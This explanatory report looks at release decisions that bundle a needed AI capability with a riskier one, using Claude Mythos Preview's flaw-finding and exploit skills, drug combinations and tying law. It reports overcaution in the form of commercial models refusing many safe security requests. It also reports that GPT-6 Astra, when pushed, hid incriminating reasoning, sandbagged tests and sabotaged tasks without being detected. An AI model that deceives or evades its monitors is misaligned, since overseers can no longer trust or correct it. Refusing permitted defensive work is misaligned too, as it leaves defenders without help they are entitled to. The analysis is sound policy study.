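# Bundling needed and riskier capabilities in a single AI release decision

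## How products and AI models are put together and released

Medicines, software and AI models usually reach people as packages. One injection may protect against several diseases, and one browser update may fix a security hole and rearrange the menus. When a package combines something people need with something riskier or less well understood, and the developer cannot yet supply the first without the second, the developer has to decide about both at once.

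Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, faced such a decision in the spring of 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text, including computer code). The company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker crash or break into a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. Linux's maintainers want to know about such a chain so they can fix it, but an intruder could use the same information to take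 over machines.

Anthropic traced this skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so there was no separate attack feature to leave out. Offering the model to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders. The flaws would have remained if Anthropic had kept the model to itself, and it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, Anthropic limited these partners to defensive work and noted that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back.

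Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read) in which the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6% to be real, though they confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Repair was much slower than discovery: maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. The gap was partly due to the early date of the count, but while it lasts, an attacker with the same model could find the unrepaired flaws.

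People disagree about how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a step up over earlier models, with the significant gains in multi-step simulated attacks. Even if the sceptics are right about the size of the risk, Anthropic would still have had to make a single release decision covering both the model's ability to repair software and its ability to attack it.

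### The terms of the decision

A release makes a product or model, or a version of it, available to people outside the team that built it. By that definition Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, if only to some fifty organisations. (Anthropic uses the word both ways in one document: the system card has a passage on the decision to release the model to a few partners, and a footnote according to which it "has not been released".)

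A component is a part, capability or behavioural property of a product that has its own benefits and risks. In a vaccine it may be an ingredient. In a language model it is more often an ability, which isn't visible as a separate part. The needed component is the one whose absence would leave people significantly worse off. In Mythos Preview, this is the ability to find software flaws so that someone can repair them. The riskier component is the one that is more likely to do harm, or whose effects the developer understands less well. In Mythos Preview, this is the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. In a coupled release decision, the developer must, at least for now, release or withhold both components together.

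In cybersecurity, the line between needed and riskier capabilities is blurred because honest security testers write exploits too. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber attacks* that a researcher may try to break into a server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw. A capability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) say a developer who cannot give different users different access faces an "all-or-nothing choice" between releasing the model, which invites misuse, and withholding it, which loses its benefits.

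In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. On June 9, it publicly released a successor with new safeguards.

### Medicines and software updates

A combination medicine or vaccine is sold as one product. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for instance, holds three weakened viruses in a single dose. The manufacturer tests the whole formulation, because ingredients can interfere with one another and a combination can have effects that its parts do not have alone. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration then reviews the evidence and licenses a particular composition, made in a particular way, for particular patients. A doctor cannot remove one virus from the vial. To sell a version without it, the manufacturer needs separate evidence, a separate licence and a way to produce it.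 Patients must therefore take the whole product or go without, unless the parts are also sold separately.

Software developers also ship in batches. On a large project, the developer gathers the separate changes that are ready by a certain date, tests them together and publishes them as a new version. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox web browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anyone who installed that version for those repairs also got whatever else Mozilla had changed. The bundling is looser than in a vaccine, though, because each change began as its own edit to the code. The developer could have shipped many of them alone with more testing, and a later update can undo a mistake.

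### How a language model comes to be

A language model is a network of simple processing units. What it can do depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. It has no list of ingredients or edits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer does not write the rules by which the model works. A training program feeds the network a very large body of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Language models are usually trained to predict the next piece of a text. To get good at this over billions of pages, a network has to pick up grammar, facts and programming, and no engineer decides where in the weights these are stored.

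A developer can first try to keep a capability out of a model before this training starts, by choosing which text to use. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, other public and private datasets and text written by other models, and it cleaned and filtered the material in several stages. Data filtering in the narrower sense leaves out material on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. Roland and colleagues regard this as the robust method, though they expect that someone with enough material and computing power could teach the model part of the subject again. It is also expensive, because a developer that wants to offer several sets of capabilities must train a separate model for each, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Roland and colleagues instead propose steering each dangerous subject into its own module during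 a single training run and switching that module off for most users. They have tried this on models of up to 5 billion weights, which is small for a commercial system.

After this first and longest stage, which developers call pretraining, comes post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant with a certain manner and limits. At this stage, the developer can teach the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing passwords, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The capability remains in the model's weights even when the model refuses to use it. Anthropic relies on this when it tests for danger, using a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview to find out what the model can do without safeguards.

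Post-training can also strengthen risky capabilities and reduce refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a specialist model that the company made by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find unknown flaws and to refuse less often when a task could help either attackers or defenders.

The developer can also try to remove a capability from the finished model through further training, called unlearning, which costs far less than training a new model. But Roland and colleagues report from earlier experiments that a little retraining on a few examples of the subject can quickly bring the capability back.

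### Hosted access and published weights

Once training ends, the model is a file of numbers, and the developer has to choose who holds it.

With hosted access, the file stays on servers that the developer controls. A user types a question into an app, or a customer's program sends one over the internet, and only the answer comes back. Because every request goes through these servers, the developer can check who is asking, keep records, cut off abusers and replace the model with a better one for everyone at once. The developer can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it classifies as dangerous.

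The model that Anthropic released in June is an example of this arrangement. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers screen Fable 5's use for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on building advanced AI. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, and the user is told which model answered. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although its weights still contain the stronger skill.

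A classifier has to infer the user's purpose from the request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be meant to repair the program or to attack somebody else who runs it. A classifier strict enough to stop the attacker would also hinder the user making repairs, so both companies also ask who the user is and give approved security professionals more freedom.

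Instead of hosting a model, a developer can publish its weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits of such open-weight models. A hospital or a bank can use one without sending its data to another company, researchers can study the weights directly, and defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own infrastructure without depending on a handful of suppliers. The framework has some credibility with its intended audience because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, develops open-weight models.

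The same document acknowledges that the developer can no longer decide who gets access, see what people do with the model or withdraw a bad version. A classifier that ran on the developer's servers does not come with the file, so new users have one only if they choose to install it. Users can train refusals away, sometimes by accident, because even harmless further training can weaken them. A single altered copy can then spread to many other users. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it. Tse and colleagues add, however, that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

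A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. By contrast, a drug company can recall a vaccine, and a software company can reverse an update, at least for most users. Once the weights are published, the developer can rely only on protections it built into them beforehand, and these have to withstand retraining by anyone who downloads the model.

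### The possible decisions

A developer with a needed and a riskier component on its hands has seven broad courses open to it.

- Release everything: it supplies the whole package to anyone who wants it.
- Release part: it removes or blocks the riskier component and supplies the rest.
- Restrict: it offers the riskier capability only to users it has checked and approved, an arrangement known as gated access.
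- Stage: it widens access step by step and decides after each step whether to go on.
- Make optional: it supplies the riskier component in such a way that each user can decline it and still have the needed one.
- Substitute: it meets the need with a different product that lacks the riskier component, even if that product does the job less well.
- Withhold: it releases nothing, for the time being or for good, and leaves the need unmet.

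A decoupling is any change that lets the developer supply the needed component without the riskier one, or with less exposure to it. Removing the riskier capability from the weights is the most thorough kind. Gated access is weaker because the developer still releases both components together, but to fewer people.

In practice, developers combine these approaches. OpenAI used both restriction and staging for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for advanced security research. On November 5, 2026, it released the model to a small group of approved customers from Daybreak Red, the level of its access programme for advanced work such as simulated attacks. Shao reports that the company planned to extend access over the following weeks to all Daybreak Red customers, but not to those on Daybreak Blue, the programme's defensive level. At the same time, OpenAI was widening early tests of its general model, GPT-6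 Astra, for defensive work. Astra is weaker than Cyber on most cyber tasks, but it may be a sufficient substitute for defenders who do not need to build attacks.

If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-6 Cyber instead, it could no longer have restricted the model or staged its release. A developer that is unsure of the risk therefore has a reason to start with hosted access. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to determine first whether it can remove the riskier capability.

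## When two capabilities can be separated

Separating two components can mean measuring each on its own, removing one, or delivering one without the other. A product may allow only one of these.

A developer can measure two capabilities separately if it has a test whose result depends on one and hardly at all on the other. It can remove the riskier one separately if it can do so and leave the needed one working about as well as before. It can deliver the needed one separately if it can give it to a user while keeping the riskier one out of that user's reach, even though the product still contains both.

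Anthropic left an attack skill in Claude Fable 5's weights but uses classifiers to keep the public from using it. In Anthropic's cyber tests, with the classifiers set to block answers outright, the model made no progress, though nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry classifiers switched off and the cyber classifiers left on. Counting Mythos 5, one set of weights would then reach users as three products. If Anthropic published the weights instead, it could still measure each skill but could not deliver one without the other.

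Removing a capability after training tends to be harder than leaving it out of training. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tried four unlearning methods on models that had learnt harmful and harmless uses of the same concepts. Every method separated the two uses far less well than training without the harmful examples did. A developer also needs to be able to measure a capability to tell whether it has removed the right one.

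Technological change affects what counts as separable. The disk drives IBM introduced in 1956 combined the magnetic disks and the heads that read them in a single unit. Customers soon needed more storage than the disks could hold, so IBM made the disks removable. Once disk capacity had caught up with demand, IBM built the disks in again.

### Four causes of coupling

Sometimes the same process produces two capabilities, so weakening one weakens the other. Mythos Preview's skills at repairing and attacking software seem to be linked in this way, since both begin with understanding how a program fails.

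Other components are packaged together but don't depend on each other. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine combines three viruses in one vial, though each would work alone. Similarly, two properties of a language model can come from the same training run without depending on each other.

Legal rules can also keep components bundled. A manufacturer that could easily fill a vial with just one of the viruses still cannot legally sell it until a regulator has licensed it. Some suppliers could sell the parts separately but choose to bundle them because they find the bundle cheaper to distribute or better at keeping a competitor out.

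A coupling is a fact of nature only when it comes from a shared mechanism. People created the other couplings and can undo them, though sometimes at great expense. These couplings often have several causes. For example, a company may bundle two ingredients to save money and get a licence for the combination, and can later cite the licence as its reason for not selling them separately. Suppliers also have an interest in passing off a commercial choice as a shared mechanism, because nobody can blame them for a fact of nature. It therefore matters who has to prove that separation is impossible.

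### One skill with two uses

The definition is hardest to apply when there seems to be only one skill. Researchers use adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than systems built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

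A gene therapist needs to predict whether an altered viral shell will hold together, and somebody designing a dangerous virus might need the same prediction. A score on this test therefore can't be used to separate a model's ability at the medical use from its ability at the harmful one. Removing the skill is no easier, because Anthropic never taught it as a separate subject. There is no obvious set of examples to filter out except much of the biology the model reasons from.

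The remaining option is to separate the capabilities at delivery, where the developer can only distinguish between users. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to divert most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Approved researchers were to get the stronger model's answers, which would also reach any approved researcher with bad intentions.

However, the test covers a small part of what a virus designer would have to do. According to Anthropic, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Other steps towards a dangerous virus may have no medical use, and a developer could perhaps block those without hindering gene therapists. Two uses that share one step may need different capabilities at the next, so whether they can be separated depends partly on how finely one divides the work.

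### How far safe and risky cyber tasks come apart

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, divided cyber work into such steps. They collected 430 vulnerable programs and set three jobs for each:

- Analysis: the model searches the code for a flaw and explains it.
- Proof of concept: the model receives a description of the flaw and produces a minimal demonstration that it is real, such as an input that crashes the program.
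- Exploit: the model uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own code on the machine.

Saebo and colleagues treat all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some merely crash a program while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each proof from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working weapon. A rating of 1 means even an expert would have major research left to do, and a rating of 4 means an attacker would need at most to swap in a different command or file name. The researchers set their main cutoff between 2 and 3, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

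To check the scale, they gave two AI models working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. With proofs rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without the proofs. With proofs rated 3, DeepSeek improved from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro improved from 11 to 18. The ratings seem to track danger, but people find them hard to assign. Any two experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and their ratings fell on the same side of the line between safe and unsafe requests in 82.4% of comparisons.

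Saebo and colleagues then ran ten AI models on every job. Seven were closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Five of those seven refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 proofs that the experts had rated 1 or 2. When analysis requests are included, these five refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The other two closed models complied more often, but their refusals matched the danger poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer proofs and 13% of the more dangerous ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the safer proofs (93%) than of the more dangerous ones (76%).

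The researchers sum this up in a score they call refusal quality:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores 0. A crude rule that accepts all analysis requests and refuses all others without examining them would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse every risky one, so it would score 430/587 + 1 − 1, or 0.733. The best of the ten models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It behaved like the crude rule, except that it also refused five analysis requests.

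Nearly all of these refusals (99.5% for the closed models) came from the provider's filters, including switches to a weaker model, rather than from the model itself. The results therefore show how well companies currently separate the safe skills from the risky ones, but not whether a better filter could do it. Some filters acted only after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had produced working proofs or exploits, which were left behind in 12 of the jobs that ended in a refusal. Stating the purpose of the work could make the separation worse. On a sample of 50 tasks, when the user claimed to be doing a university lab assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37% of safe requests instead of 53%, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 21% of risky requests instead of 55%.

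The three open-weight models in the study refused almost nothing. Among the jobs whose results the researchers could check automatically, the models completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. One would expect such similar rates if both kinds of work used the same mechanism, but three models are too few to establish that they do. Saebo and colleagues also chose the checkable jobs for convenience rather than at random, and ran each model only once.

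Refusing safe requests hinders defenders. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face found that leading commercial models would not help with critical parts of its response and switched to open-weight models.

### Risks that come with every copy

Filters and access lists can help when the riskier component is a capability, because the harm comes from how people use it. Other properties of a model are risky whoever the user is.

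OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at doing only what it had permission to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Astra was also harder to monitor. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems check it for signs of trouble. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals messages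 inside innocent-looking text.

Astra behaves better than Sol, but its reasoning is less revealing, and users can't get the first without the second. Limiting access to trusted users would not separate them, because the danger lies in what the model might do unasked, whoever is using it. The remaining alternative is to keep using Sol and give up the improvement. OpenAI monitors all the work in which outside customers let Astra operate tools, which may catch some bad actions but doesn't make Astra's reasoning more revealing.

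It is difficult even to measure the two properties separately. If the flags in the simulation came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a model whose written reasoning is less incriminating would be flagged less often for the same conduct. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could then come from being harder to monitor. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also found better behaviour in other tests, such as those in realistic browsing and office settings.

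It is also unclear why the two changes came together. They may have a common cause, such as a general gain in the model's control over its own output, which could make them hard to separate. They may also be unrelated results of one development process, in which case a later model could have both the good conduct and readable reasoning. Either way, whoever decides on a release in the meantime has to accept or reject the two changes together.

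### How courts count products

US competition law restricts tying, in which a seller with power over one product forces its buyers to take a second. Tying requires two products, so a court must first decide whether the seller has joined two products or made one. US courts have treated this as a separate question since the 1950s.

The usual way to count the products in a bundle comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984). East Jefferson Hospital, in the New Orleans area, had agreed to use only one firm's anaesthetists. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist outside that firm, sued after the hospital turned down his application. The hospital argued that it sold surgery and anaesthesia as one integrated service.

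The Court disagreed, holding that the number of products depends on the demand for each and not on how they function together. Surgery and anaesthesia could therefore be separate products even though hardly anyone wants an operation without anaesthesia. The Court had earlier treated machines and their supplies as separate products, although one was useless without the other. The test was whether there was enough separate demand for anaesthesia to make it efficient to offer it separately. The judges concluded that surgery and anaesthesia were two products because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, the hospital itemised the service on its bills, and other hospitals often let people choose. The hospital still won, because 70% of the patients living in the parish went elsewhere for treatment and it had too little power to force its anaesthetists on anyone.

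A separate-demand test would treat finding flaws and writing exploits as two products if enough defenders wanted to buy the first skill alone and a developer could efficiently sell it that way. The second condition matters more with a language model, because customers may want flaw-finding without exploit-writing even if nobody yet knows how to separate them.

The test proved hard to apply in the US government's case against Microsoft, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2001. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft set out to tie its web browser, Internet Explorer, more closely to its Windows operating system. It took the browser off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and it put browser code into the same files as code that Windows needed to run. Deleting those files to remove the browser would have crippled the computer.

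Microsoft argued, in effect, that the browser and the operating system shared a mechanism. Its expert testified that the same lines of code provided web browsing and performed essential functions of the operating system. Government experts answered that the files were bundles of separate functions, and one of Microsoft's own documents suggested that some of those functions belonged only to the browser. The appeals court let stand the finding that Microsoft had chosen to package separable things together. Microsoft offered no specific justification for mixing the code or for blocking the browser's removal, and the court ruled that both had unlawfully protected its monopoly.

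The court did not hold Microsoft liable for a part of the Windows design for which the company gave a technical reason. Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft explained that features such as the help system relied on technology that a rival browser, Netscape Navigator, did not support, and the government failed to rebut this.

A lower court had also found Microsoft guilty of tying under the ordinary rule, which makes certain ties illegal without weighing their benefits. The appeals judges were reluctant to apply that rule to platform software, on which other programs run. They reasoned that separate demand reflects what customers bought before anyone had combined the products, and what competitors sold who had not combined them. Separate demand would have counted against the first carmaker to build in a starter motor, because people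 were still buying starters separately. Software companies without market power also routinely bundled new functions into their systems, which suggested that bundling had real advantages. If every copy of Windows came with browser functions, developers of other programs could rely on them instead of supplying their own. The judges had found only four earlier cases of software tied to a software platform, and thought this too little experience to justify banning such ties outright. They sent the tying claim back for the lower court to weigh harms against benefits, and limited their reasoning to platform software.

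Security companies sold code-scanning and attack-simulation tools as separate products long before one AI model could do both, but this history does not show that a developer can now separate the two capabilities within the model.

A more serious limitation is that the separate-demand test was made for a law about buyers and competition. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that forcing a customer to buy something he would not have bought from anyone does not harm competition, because no rival loses a sale. But a model that can find and exploit flaws may harm the owner of a hacked server, who was never a customer. The attacker may well be a customer, and the test counts his wish for both skills together as ordinary demand.

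Competition does not protect the server's owner either. In an example the Court took from an earlier case, one of a dozen food shops refuses to sell flour without sugar, which hardly restrains the sugar trade as long as the other shops sell flour by itself. If eleven of twelve AI developers sold a model that could repair software but not attack it, buyers would likewise be free to choose, but an attacker would choose the twelfth developer's model, which could do both.

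## Judging the whole package and judging each part

Even if two components could be separate products, releasing them together can do more good than harm. A developer can ask whether the package as a whole is worth having or whether each component makes it better, and the answers can be opposite for the same release.

### The two tests

Let V be the expected benefit of a release minus its expected harm, counted over everyone it affects, including people who never use the product. Releasing nothing has a value of 0. If A is the needed component and B the riskier one, the value of the package is

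V(A+B) = V(A) + V(B) + I

where I is the interaction, meaning whatever the components do together beyond the sum of what each does alone. It is positive if B makes A work better, and negative if B makes A more dangerous.

The whole-package test compares the package with releasing nothing:

release A+B if V(A+B) > 0

The part-by-part test compares it with everything the developer could release instead that leaves B out:

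include B only if V(A+B) > V(R) for every available release R without B

The alternatives include A by itself if the developer can supply it, an older version, a substitute, and no release at all.

Suppose A is worth 90 a year and B is worth −35, in lives, money or any other unit, and the two don't interact. The package is worth 55, so it passes the whole-package test. If the developer can supply A alone, B fails the part-by-part test, because the package is worth less than A alone. If A alone is unavailable and there is no substitute, B passes, because the only alternative is to release nothing. The tests give different results only when some available release without B is worth more than the package. A different product worth 60 would therefore also make B fail, even if A alone were unavailable.

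The result can reverse if the capabilities interact. If B made A worth 50 more, the package would be worth 105, and B would pass the part-by-part test even though it does harm by itself.

The part-by-part test compares the package with the best release that lacks the component, whatever else that release lacks. Removing only one component at a time can miss a better release that lacks several. Suppose a developer has a program worth 90 and adds a remote-access feature and a monitor that watches for abuse of it. With both additions, the program is worth 85. Without the monitor it is worth 30, because nobody would notice an intruder. Without remote access it is worth 80, because the monitor slows the program down and has nothing to watch. Removing either addition alone therefore makes the program worse, even though removing both would bring it back to 90.

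If every component of a package passes the part-by-part test, the package is better than any available release that leaves something out. Passing the whole-package test shows only that the package is better than releasing nothing.

### What a delay costs

A developer that cannot release A alone today may be able to in six months, so it has to choose between waiting and releasing both components now.

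Take a horizon of one year, and let d be the fraction of the year that the separation takes. If the developer waits, people get nothing until the separation is finished and A alone afterwards, which yields 90(1−d). If it ships both now and removes B later, people get 55 a year until the separation and 90 a year after it. That comes to 90−35d. From this the developer has to subtract L, the harm from the early release that removing B later cannot undo:

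value of shipping now = 90 − 35d − L

Waiting is better if 90(1−d) is greater than 90 − 35d − L, which simplifies to L > 55d.

| Time to separate | Value of waiting for A | Value of shipping both now, before subtracting L | Waiting is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82.5 | 87.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 months | 67.5 | 81.3 | 13.8 |
| 6 months | 45.0 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 12 months | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

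If B's harm ended on the day the developer removed it, L would be 0 and shipping at once would always be better than waiting. B would do harm in the meantime, but people would gain more from A than they lost through B, and waiting would deprive them of the difference. Such harm justifies a delay only if it is greater than the benefit of A, and then the package fails the whole-package test anyway. To justify delaying a package that is worth having, the developer has to point to harm that it could not stop by removing B later.

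This is narrower than the everyday meaning of irreversible. Nobody can undo a death, but if B causes deaths at a steady rate while it is on the market, removing it sooner prevents some of them, so they belong in the yearly figure of −35. L is for harm that the developer sets in motion by releasing B at all, such as a dangerous method that becomes public on the first day.

For an AI model, L depends heavily on whether the developer has published the weights, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The people who want the riskier capability have the most reason to keep their old copies. Suppose these copies continue to do net harm at a rate of 35 a year after the developer publishes a safer version. If we count only the harm in the rest of the first year, L is 35(1−d), and waiting is better if separating the capabilities takes less than about 20 weeks. If the copies do harm at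 the same rate for two more years, waiting is better if separating them takes up to a year.

L is often a small chance of a very large harm. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected cost of 20, which would justify waiting a little over four months. This estimate is easy to dispute because nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened. The length of the delay is uncertain too. If the developer expects a separation to take three months and it takes nine, the threshold rises from about 14 to 41, and if the separation fails, people have waited without any benefit.

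### How US drug law judges combinations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a version of the part-by-part test to prescription medicines that combine several drugs in fixed amounts. Its rule, section 300.50 of the federal drug regulations, requires each drug to contribute to the effects the manufacturer claims. The dose of each must also make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need the drugs together, according to LegalFix's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans*.

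The rule allows a manufacturer to add a component that makes the main drug safer, more effective, or harder to abuse, even if the component treats nothing itself. Carbidopa, for example, does not relieve Parkinson's disease on its own. It stops the body from breaking down another drug, levodopa, before that drug reaches the brain, so patients need less levodopa and feel less nausea.

To satisfy the rule, a manufacturer typically runs a late-stage trial in which some patients take the combination and others take one of its drugs alone. Premier Consulting's *Fixed-Dose Combination Products* (2017) looked at combinations the FDA had approved through a route that lets manufacturers rely partly on existing studies. Although most combinations consist of drugs the FDA has already approved, two-thirds of those examined had needed at least one mid-stage or late-stage trial, and about a third had needed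 more than four. In 2015 the agency proposed extending the requirement to many non-prescription combinations and to separate drugs sold in one pack (Brennan, *Proposed Rule Would Revise Regulations on Fixed-Combination Drugs*, 2015).

The rule requires each component to contribute but applies the safety standard to the combination, so it differs slightly from the part-by-part test. A component could relieve a little pain but do more harm than that relief is worth, and the combination might still count as safe and effective. The clause about dosage lets the FDA deal with such a component without banning it.

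### Paracetamol in opioid tablets

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, relieves pain at ordinary doses and damages the liver at high ones. US manufacturers have long combined it with opioids such as hydrocodone and oxycodone. The two drugs relieve pain in different ways, so a patient may need less of the opioid. But a patient who takes extra tablets, because of worse pain or opioid dependence, also takes extra paracetamol. Some patients add ordinary paracetamol from a pharmacy without realising that their prescription already contains it.

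*Acetaminophen-induced acute liver failure* (Larson, Polson and colleagues, 2005) covered 662 patients with sudden liver failure at 22 specialist centres in the United States. Paracetamol caused 275 of the cases (42%). Nearly half of these patients had overdosed by accident, and 63% of that group had been using a product that also contained an opioid. Of all the paracetamol patients, 27% died without a transplant and 8% received one. The study shows that combination products were common in these accidental poisonings, but not how often patients who take them come to harm, because it included only the most serious cases.

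In June 2009, the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 17 to recommend taking the prescription combinations off the market, which would have left doctors to prescribe the drugs separately. They also voted 36 to 1 that any combinations that stayed should carry the agency's most prominent warning.

The FDA kept the combinations, but in January 2011 it asked manufacturers to limit paracetamol to 325 mg per tablet or capsule, and it required the warning about liver injury. Some products had contained as much as 750 mg. Manufacturers had three years to comply, and all of them had stopped selling the stronger versions by the end of March 2014. The agency said in 2014 that it knew of no data showing that the benefit of more than 325 mg per tablet outweighed the added risk to the liver.

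This is the part-by-part test applied to a quantity, since paracetamol passed as an ingredient but the amount above 325 mg failed. The alternative was a weaker tablet, which manufacturers already knew how to make. A patient staying within the usual daily maximum of 4,000 mg can take twelve tablets of 325 mg, compared with eight of 500 mg or five of 750 mg. The limit therefore gave patients more room for error, though anyone who took enough tablets could still poison themselves.

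Orandi, McLeod and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined what happened after the 2011 announcement. Hospital admissions for poisoning with both paracetamol and an opioid had been rising by about 11% a year before it, and then fell by about 11% a year. The rate fell from roughly 12 per 100,000 admissions just before the announcement to 4 per 100,000 at the end of 2019. In a separate group of specialist hospitals, the share of acute liver failure cases that involved both drugs fell from 27% to 5%.

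The timing of the turn is consistent with the limit having worked, but other changes in those years would have had a similar effect. US doctors began to prescribe fewer opioids, and in October 2014 the government tightened its controls on hydrocodone combinations. Until then, it had regulated them less strictly than hydrocodone alone, which gave doctors a legal reason to prefer the combined tablet. The limit probably deserves some of the credit, but we can't tell how much by comparing trends before and after it.

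### The case for judging the package

Patients and users receive the whole product, so its total effect is what matters to them. A developer that adds up separate estimates for A and B may miss how they interact, and one that subtracts B's estimated effect from the total may misjudge A. The figure of 90 is for A alone, a product that may never have existed. With a language model, the developer will not know how much removing B weakens A until it tries.

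Testing each part also takes time. To compare every combination of two drugs, researchers need four groups of patients: one takes neither, one takes only the first, one takes only the second, and one takes both. With five drugs, they need 32 groups. The groups must also be larger, because one component usually adds less than the whole package. If B adds a third as much benefit as the package, a trial needs roughly nine times as many patients to detect it with the same confidence. While the trial runs, people who need A go without it unless the developer supplies the package.

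The estimates are also less certain for a part than for the whole. Suppose the developer has separate estimates of 55 for the package and 90 for A alone, each with a standard error (a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off) of 20. The package's value is 2.75 standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence that it is worth having. The estimate for B is the difference between the two, −35. It combines the errors of both, so its standard error is about 28, and it is only 1.2 standard errors below zero. Evidence that justifies releasing the package may therefore be too weak to show that B makes it worse. A trial that compares the two versions directly, under the same conditions, can reduce this uncertainty.

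These are good reasons to doubt a precise score for each part and to consider the resources needed to produce one, but they do not show that B belongs in the package. If a developer can supply A without B and cannot tell whether B helps or harms, that uncertainty is not a reason to include B.

### What a needed component can carry

The problem with the whole-package test is that it allows more harm from B when A is needed more. If A is worth 90, the package passes as long as B does less than 90 of harm. If A repairs a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, and is worth 900, the limit on B's harm rises to 900. The test also doesn't require B to be related to A. A company could attach intrusive data collection to an urgent security update, and the update would pass as long as the repair was worth more than the lost privacy.

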